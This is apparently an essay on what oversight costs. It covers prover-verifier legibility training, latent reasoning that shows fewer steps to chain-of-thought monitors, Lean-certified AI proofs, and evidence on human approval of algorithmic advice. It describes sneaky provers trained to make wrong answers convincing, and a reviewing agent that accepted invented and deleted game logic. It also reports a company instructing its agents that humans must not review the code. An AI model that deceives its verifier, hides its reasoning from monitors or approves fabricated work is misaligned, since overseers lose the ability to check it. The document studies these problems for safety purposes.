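The experiment began with a prover rewarded only for right answers. It became highly accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions got longer. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions written before this training, but they were noticeably slower and less accurate on solutions from the trained model. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got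 wrong, where people most need a check.

#### Helpful and sneaky provers

To keep the solutions readable, the team trained a prover and a much smaller verifier against each other in rounds. Each round had two stages:

1. A fresh verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions by the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practiced against that verifier. For each problem it received an instruction to be either *helpful* or *sneaky*. A helpful prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a sneaky one should write a wrong solution that convinces it.

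The most successful reward rule uses V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution with V′ of zero or less earns −1. Any other solution earns +V′ if it fits the prover's role and −V′ if it doesn't. A helpful prover therefore gains most from a correct solution that the verifier scores well above average, and loses reward if a solution with such a score is wrong. The sneaky prover supplies the mistakes that the next verifier has to learn to catch.

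Over the rounds, the helpful prover got more problems right, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it solved many more problems than the original model, and people could judge its work just as well. The sneaky prover's mistakes were obvious early on but later became subtle, such as a single wrong translation from words into an equation. The contractors caught fewer of them as training went on, though this finding came from a pilot study with design flaws.

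None of the training used human judgments of readability. The prover learned to satisfy a small verifier model, and its solutions also became easier for people to check, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. This suggests that a small model can sometimes stand in for a human overseer. But when the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly from round to round, though this comparison came from a flawed pilot.

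#### How large the tax was

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that a prover trained to be checkable reached about 60% accuracy, while one trained only for right answers reached about 80%. The legibility tax, meaning the accuracy lost by training for checkability, was therefore about 20 percentage points. The checkable prover failed on about twice as many problems and gave about a quarter fewer right answers.

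For a user, the tax also depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns $1 and acting on a wrong one costs L dollars. A user who has to accept all of the first prover's answers gets 80 − 20L dollars from a hundred problems. A user of the second prover would get $60 if a checker sorted its answers perfectly. The two amounts are equal when L is 1, so the checkable prover is better when a mistake costs more than a right answer earns.

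No real checker is perfect. If the checker rejects a tenth of the right answers and accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, the second user gets 54 − 4L, and the break-even point moves to about $1.60. Relative to the value of a right answer, a mistake in medicine or bridge design costs far more than that. In advertising it often costs less, and in those cases the less checkable system would be worth more to its user.

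#### How strong the verifier has to be

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check, possibly because the verifier could not judge them. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

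A thousandfold gap between prover and verifier was workable in grade-school arithmetic, where a small model can follow every step and more computing power in the prover doesn't make the subject any deeper. The same gap might be far too wide in a subject where the prover uses ideas that the verifier, such as a human overseer, doesn't have.

Twenty points may overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to make its reasoning checkable. Kirchner and colleagues had the model use the same text to work out its answer and to convince the verifier. They suggest that a prover might lose little or no accuracy if it could work out the answer first and write the checkable version afterwards, as a mathematician uses scrap paper before writing a proof. The prover trained only for accuracy was also less accurate and easier to read earlier in training, so the size of the gap depends on when its training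 stops.

Other reasons suggest that the tax would be higher elsewhere. Every training problem had a known answer, and in mathematics people expect to put their reasons into words. Kirchner and colleagues contrast this with recognizing faces. Most people recognize a friend at once but can't explain how. A system restricted to claims it could justify in writing would lose most of its ability to recognize faces, and the programmer's hunch about troublesome code is more like recognizing a face than doing arithmetic.

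### Translating a finished answer

Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tried the scrap-paper idea. They first trained a *solver* only to get right answers. They then froze it and trained a second model, the *translator*, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong. As in the earlier game, a sneaky version of the translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and the verifier learns to tell the two versions' solutions apart.

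Kim and Lee separate correctness from checkability, which Kirchner's definition of completeness had combined. A prover can fail on some problems and still be checkable, as long as the verifier accepts its right solutions and rejects every wrong one. They prove that the stable outcomes of their game are exactly those in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and produces solutions that are checkable in this sense.

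A test of the method used 1,024 grade-school problems, with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as verifier.

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Translator working from the solver's solutions | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained by a method like that of Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

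The solver and the translator differ by a single problem out of 1,024. For the single prover, the tax was almost 35 points.

The translator was almost certain to preserve the solver's accuracy, because training penalizes it for changing the solver's answer. On test problems it kept the answer 99.8% of the time. This accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the legibility tax is gone. There is also little evidence that the translated solutions are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They report that the solutions became shorter and better organized, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

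The comparison with the single prover may also overstate the translator's benefit. The single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator started from a complete solution. Kim and Lee mention this as another possible main cause of the tax in their experiment. If so, letting the single prover reason first might have removed much of the gap without a translator.

Nearly half of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator has to present those too. The trainers know the right answers, so during training the translator loses reward when it makes a wrong answer look convincing. Nobody supplies the right answer to a new problem, so the translator may argue persuasively for a mistake, and safety then depends on the verifier noticing. A useful follow-up would count the right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts, since those numbers determine how much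 of the solver's output an overseer can use.

The translator helps with only part of the problem of uncheckable knowledge. Suppose a solver, trained on thousands of past repairs, predicts that a pump will fail within a month. If the pump's vibration record contains a pattern that engineers recognize as wear, a translator can point to it, and the engineers can use the warning without knowing how the solver reached it. But if the prediction depends on a faint pattern across forty measurements that has no known meaning, the translator may have no argument to write.

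### Reasoning that is not written down

An overseer can learn something from a model's chain of thought only if the model reasons there. An ordinary language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, rereading its text before each one. A model with a *latent reasoning* architecture instead passes its internal numbers directly to the next stage of its computation, so it can reason for a long time without producing text.

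*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in May 2026, shows that experts disagree about whether such architectures will take over. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. UK AISI considers written reasoning one of the strongest sources of oversight available and notes that overseers would lose it if latent reasoning replaced it.

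A model that reasons in lists of thousands of numbers, called latent reasoning, might reason faster or better than one that has to put each thought into words, because such a list can hold much more information than a single word. But models learn to reason in text from an enormous supply of human writing, and developers can find mistakes by reading that reasoning. If latent reasoning turned out to be much more efficient, a company that kept to text would be at a competitive disadvantage on every task. Developers might keep using text for its convenience if the gain were small.

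Models with existing designs are also getting better at reasoning without text. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, the Institute reported in December 2026 that a frontier model could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

A separate group reached a similar range for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3 minutes. The group had previously forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

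The new estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the model would fail at much longer problems. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of problems, which left too few hard problems to show where it begins to fail. A direct calculation gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours. The group then added ten imaginary sets of much longer problems, assumed that the model would solve none of them, and got about 19 minutes. With three imaginary sets, they got about 43 minutes. The rise since GPT-5.5 is large in every case, but the exact number is uncertain.

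This change can happen without anyone aiming for it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's reasoning without written steps improves as the model gets better at predicting text, and also with some changes in architecture. Since better prediction is a main aim of the first stage of training, ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought GPT-6 Astra was reasoning less in visible text.

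The test results for GPT-6 Astra also indicate how much written reasoning helps an overseer. In one set of 263 cases, the model monitored another system for harmful behavior, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. It caught 99% of the harmful cases when it could read the system's reasoning as well as its actions, and 54% when it saw only the actions. GPT-5.5 caught 99% and 56%. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.5 at most other tasks, yet it was no better at judging actions alone. Both models had to answer immediately, so a monitor with time to think might do better, but the result fits the informed oversight problem, in which a more intelligent overseer doesn't make up for missing information.

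Models still need to write out their reasoning when a task is long. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, it would take between four and five years to grow from 20 minutes now to a full working day. But the rise from 3 minutes to about 19 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is more than two and a half doublings, so the old rate may be a poor guide to how long overseers will have reasoning to read.

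## When the answer can be checked but the search cannot

For some tasks in mathematics and programming, a certificate lets the overseer confirm an answer without restricting how the AI system finds it, so requiring a check is only a small disadvantage. These tasks are the best counterexamples to Christiano's argument, and AI systems made great progress on them in 2026.

### Factoring 8,051

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes fail and the 23rd, 83, works, since 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone who receives the two factors can confirm them with one multiplication.

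A cleverer searcher might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Another might have a hunch that 83 is a factor. In every case, the check is to multiply 83 by 97.

The gap between finding and checking widens as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes by the school method with about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which take a fraction of a second. It would need more than 10^295 divisions to find those primes from their product by trying every prime. Much faster methods exist, but they are still vastly slower than multiplying.

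*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every possible group. To check a proposed group, a program only has to look up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 friendships.

This kind of check can often confirm that something exists but not that it doesn't. A list of 300 names proves that the group exists, but if an AI system reports that there is no such group, there is no known short proof to check. A delivery company can easily add up the length of a proposed route but can't easily tell whether a shorter one exists. The overseer can confirm that the answer is good enough to use without knowing whether it is the best. That is usually enough in competition, where the route only has to be shorter than a rival's.

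### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

People check long proofs slowly and sometimes badly. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

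Lean is a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a small program can check every step. In early August 2026, a team at Anthropic set its AI model Claude to write a simplified version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In earlier attempts, Claude agents had lost track of the project, but this time dozens of them finished it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They wrote 13 million lines and used about six billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) dates the announcement to September 4.

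According to Anthropic's technical write-up, the humans sometimes suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A separate program confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. Nobody had to read the other 13 million lines to trust the result, because if an agent had left out a step, the proof would have failed the check.

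Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, so this project shows how little it now takes to produce a certificate but is weak evidence about discovery. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same proof, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

On October 26, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

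The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. The theorem is true but its proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves it in a different way. Expert readers had accepted an argument that Lean would have rejected, so in this case checking in Lean was stricter than expert review.

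#### New results

AI systems also proved new theorems. One concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant of a larger grid has a fast method of calculation, in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the grid's width *n*. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP, open since the late 1970s, is that the permanent has no such method.

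On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that any such method for the permanent needs at least

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3))

steps, where *c* is a constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing with *n*, so no fixed power of *n* is enough for large grids.

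Both proofs came with Lean versions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that these certify correctness well beyond what mathematicians normally require of a journal paper. Days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean version of that proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

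The clearest case of an opaque search with a checkable answer came on October 6, when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Its proof had a Lean certificate before any human understood it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for many years and who compared the paper to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". An overseer who required only a certificate could use the theorem that day, while one who insisted on following the argument would have had to reject it, at least for the time being.

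Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. A system that usually fails is hard to use in a field without a checker, because people have to work out which answers to trust. A checker lets them discard the failures automatically.

#### The price of a certificate

Certificates still take work to produce. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step in a well-known proof that is obvious enough to leave out of a written version but very complicated to formalize in Lean. The step is only the claim that a computer can carry out a few simple operations quickly. That difficulty seemed to explain why one of OpenAI's results had no certificate. But OpenAI released one before the post appeared, and an update to the post suggested that readers might ignore all of it.

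Some of the work of making an answer checkable may also help the AI find it. Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because Claude can use partial proofs to test its ideas. This contrasts with the legibility tax, where training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate.

### Rebuilding a game from its machine code

Software offers a similar check when the goal is to reproduce something that already exists. Video game companies usually distribute only machine code, which runs on a computer but is very hard for people to read or change. In *matching decompilation*, hobbyists write new source code for each function until the original compiler turns it into exactly the same bytes as in the original game.

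An AI agent can repeat this test for hours without a person grading its work. In late 2025, Chris Lewis, who rebuilds Nintendo 64 games, took about eleven weeks to raise the matched share of *Snowboard Kids 2* from 20% to 25%. He then ran Claude in an unattended loop, and about two weeks later the share had reached 45%, according to a chart reproduced by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The loop started with the simplest functions, so the later ones probably took longer.

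In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes using the same kind of agent without a reliable test. Three agents rebuilt a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their work. After a month, they had covered about 80% of the game, and their version started up and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong because the agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed other parts. The reviewing agent had accepted these changes when the others justified them in comments, and had not compared the code with the original.

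Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail check of each function against the original. By October 2026, 83% of the functions matched byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. The 80% from the first month was not limited to exact matches. An AI overseer had approved bad work because the code was readable and the explanation plausible, neither of which affects the byte test.

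On October 15, decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) quotes the site's administrator as saying that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the change to better tools and years of earlier volunteer work as well as AI.

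A bank can use the same method when it replaces an old program, by running both versions on the same payments and comparing the results. This works only because the old program supplies the right answers. A company that wants a new game, or a payment system that does something different, has no such answers to compare against.

### Why a reliable check speeds up training

A checker can also supply the score that a model learns from, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Researchers call this training on verifiable rewards.

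Speed is part of the benefit. If a person needs ten minutes to judge a solution, judging 100,000 of them takes more than eight years of full-time work. A program can judge them in parallel in much less time.

The grader's accuracy matters even more on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the grader accepts every right solution but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the grader accepts 100 right solutions and 999 wrong ones. More than 90% of the rewards go to wrong solutions, so the model learns to make the mistakes that the grader accepts. On an easy problem that the model solves half the time, the same grader would give only about 1% of the rewards to wrong solutions.

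A fairly good human judge can train a model on easy work, but on work the model rarely gets right, the judge's wrong approvals outnumber the correct ones. A proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, so a model can keep learning from its rare successes. This is a good reason to expect fast progress where computers can verify results, and progress in mathematics has been fast. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and checking them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. This speed doesn't prove that verification is the cause, since AI companies have also put a great deal of effort into mathematics.

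This progress is reassuring for oversight only if the skills don't carry over to tasks that no checker covers. A model that learns to plan and test ideas on millions of checkable problems may also become better at pricing products or negotiating contracts. Its owner would then have a more capable system for such tasks.

### What the check leaves out

A certificate does not help if people stated the wrong claim. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts its customer list, but specifies only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets this specification, because an empty list is in order. The company also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

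Small differences between a formal claim and its description can remain in expert work. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. The weaker bound is still enough to disprove the hypothesis, but Lean had not checked the exact figure in the paper.

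People may also want qualities they can't put into a test. Lewis, as quoted in Willison's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (2025), thinks a good match should look like something a programmer of the period would plausibly have written. Code can produce exactly the right bytes and still be very hard to change, which the byte test can't detect. Human reviewers may notice the problem, but reviewing the code takes effort.

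Most business and political plans have no such checker. A city considering a tram line can use a program to confirm that the timetable is possible and the budget adds up, but not that people will leave their cars at home. If an AI system predicts that they will, based on patterns in other cities that no planner can follow, the overseer faces the same choice as with the particle accelerator.

### Guaranteed safe AI

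*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a way to extend certificates to actions in the world. The design has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's surroundings behave, a *safety specification* states what must not happen, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

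Suppose an AI system sets insulin doses, and the specification is that a patient's blood sugar must not fall below 70. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 30 to 60. If the patient's level is 160, it can safely fall by 90, so the verifier approves any dose up to 90/60 = 1.5 units. The overseer doesn't need to know how the system chose the dose.

One objection is that someone has to check the world model. If the patient has just exercised and each unit now lowers the level by 75, a dose of 1.5 units takes it to about 48, which is dangerous. The proof contains no error, but the world model it relies on is wrong about how this patient now responds.

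The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues propose needs only as much detail as the specification and the system's setting require, so a model for an insulin pump can leave out the stock market. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution by allowing for more possibilities than will occur. The guarantee can also cover a set of world models, which helps when experts disagree about which one is right.

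This makes the objection less serious for a pump, where doctors can measure how patients respond. But a cautious range can still rule out better treatment. If the designers widen it to 30–75 to allow for exercise, the largest approved dose falls to 1.2 units. Suppose an AI system has worked out, from signs no doctor can interpret, that this patient's level will fall by exactly 45 per unit. It could safely give 2 units, but the verifier will still stop at 1.2 because the overseer can't confirm the prediction and so can't add it to the world model. A competitor's pump that acted on such unconfirmed predictions would treat the patient better whenever they were right.

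The advances of 2026 mostly help with the verifier. Agents that can write 43 million lines of checked proof can probably prove far more about a complicated machine than engineers could in 2024. Proof alone can't show that a patient's body follows the model, so people still have to take measurements. Measurement is hardest where plans depend on how other people will react. To guarantee that a new tax would not cause a recession, a government would have to allow for so many possible reactions that the verifier would probably reject every proposal, even leaving taxes unchanged.

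## What it costs to require human approval

When no program can check an AI system's answer, organizations usually ask a person to approve it. This can reduce performance in three ways. Suppose a bank's AI system recommends lending to a bakery. The loan officer may take three weeks to reach the file, and by then the bakery has borrowed elsewhere. She may misread the accounts and refuse. Or she may read them correctly and still refuse, because the recommendation depends on a pattern in card payments that she cannot confirm.

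A refusal directly supports Christiano's argument only if the officer refused because no one could confirm the pattern. The bank can hire more officers to shorten the delay and train them to make fewer mistakes, but neither step would let anyone confirm the pattern.

### Experiments with people and AI systems

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average combination would beat about 41% of the scores that the better of the two gets alone.

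This is a demanding comparison, since a manager may not know in advance whether the person or the AI system is better. A combination of the two can also perform worse than the AI system alone but better than the person alone.

Combining people with AI improved results when people were better than AI to begin with and worsened them when AI was better, according to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work. Combinations also did better on tasks that involve creating content. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time and giving people the final decision made the results worse.

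If a reviewer replaces every answer from an AI system that she disagrees with, the final answers are just her own. If the system is right 80% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, the pair will be right 70% of the time. The pair can do better than the system alone only if she can tell when to overrule it.

The pooled average can't show why people disagreed at the wrong times. Some participants may have misjudged the evidence they had, while others may have had none. The experiments used AI systems from before mid-2023. Newer systems are better than people at more tasks, so if the same pattern holds, requiring approval will now reduce performance more often.

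Combining human and AI answers without giving anyone a veto can work better than requiring human approval. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two make different mistakes.

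If two doctors are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an AI system is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote of the three is right about 83% of the time. The doctors correct the system in 9.8% of cases and wrongly outvote it in 7.2%. The vote therefore loses some knowledge that only the system has, but gains slightly more from the doctors' knowledge.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

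Bail judges decide whether defendants go home before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied them in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offense, which the city measures by new arrests. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention, which the judge can overrule.

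A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 80 will be people the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The economists could therefore use misconduct rates among each judge's released defendants to estimate what the detained ones would have done. Without using the random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

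Researchers found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 24 more cases for every 1,000 defendants released. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

The loss came from human error. The judges had learned how the scoring worked, and they received a report with every factor in the scores, along with information the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charges. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release.

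In this court, the judges had knowledge the algorithm lacked, and a few of them used it well. Removing their power to overrule the algorithm would have reduced misconduct on average, but the court would have lost what the best judges added.

The study also contains indirect evidence about the value of opaque reasoning. The points system, which is simple enough to work out by hand, predicted misconduct among released defendants about as well as a more sophisticated algorithm that combines hundreds of small decision rules. Requiring a method that judges could follow therefore sacrificed very little accuracy, at least with the limited facts in a court file.

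Human approval also provides less independent protection than it seems to. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges saw recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision. Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct.

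### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants, those who seemed to hire against the test's recommendations hired worse workers on average. The economists concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they know something it misses.

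Human error explains less here than in the bail study. A test like this relies on a statistical link between applicants' answers and their later performance, and a manager can't confirm that link by interviewing one person. Some managers may have rejected good advice for that reason. But the company can confirm the link by recording how long its new workers stay, and in jobs with high turnover, that record builds up quickly.

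### AI diagnosis and the doctor's approval

In October 2026, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the system was right 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and web searches and 22% without. It also reports that the system scored 80% on emergency cases and the doctors 47%.

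The doctors were generalists, but hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not show what would happen to patients.

These figures compare the system alone with doctors alone, so they give only a rough range for how much requiring approval would lower accuracy. Doctors would get 36% of the hard cases right if they accepted only the diagnoses they would have reached themselves, and 83% if they accepted all of the system's diagnoses. Requiring approval could therefore lower accuracy on these cases by anywhere from 0 to 47 percentage points.

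How much is lost by requiring a doctor's approval depends on how much easier it is to confirm a diagnosis than to think of it. A doctor who would never have considered a rare metabolic disease can often order a blood test for it once someone suggests it. In that case, the system is better at finding the possible diagnosis, and the doctor can still check it. More is lost when the system has weighed thirty weak signs and no single test would settle the question.

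Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. The study could help separate these cases if the researchers record which correct diagnoses the doctors reject and whether another test could have persuaded them.

### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

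Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company kept up mostly by reviewing less:

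| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By a rough calculation, if the company had kept human review at 89% and each reviewer had kept the old workload, it could have handled about 1.5 times its original number of changes, or half of what it actually accepted. All of that shortfall would have come from slow review. AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance, but they needed no more rounds of revision, and nothing in the study suggests that reviewers were unable to understand them.

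The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so dropping some reviews caused no sudden rise in visible failures. But people reverse a change only when they notice a problem. He and colleagues point out that their measures don't capture how hard code is to maintain, which is one of Christiano's examples of something nobody can measure directly. The company could be accumulating hard-to-maintain code without any sign of it in these numbers.

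Other studies find similar pressure on reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it.

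Most reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more changes to review and low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and those who used AI reviewers found it no easier to keep up. One company, StrongDM, instructed its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

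Companies already have a reason to stop requiring human approval when reviewers could understand the work but don't have time to review it. This supports Christiano's worry that competition will erode oversight, but not his explanation of why.

### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much AI-assisted coding ends up in finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, developers saved 180% more batches of code changes. They worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more software releases.

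The economists explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. Suppose the previous stage's output grows by a factor of G while the human work stays the same. With the values that best fit the oldest tool, which only completes lines of code, the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 43%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 59%. After the five such steps between lines of code and releases, an unlimited supply of code produces only about 9% more releases. The measured increase for this tool was 10%. Newer agents raise releases further, probably because they also help with the later stages.

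The human work in this model includes design, coordination and testing as well as review, and the study doesn't measure review separately. The model also assumes that nobody can use an AI system's output until a person has reviewed it, so it can't show what a company would gain by skipping the review.

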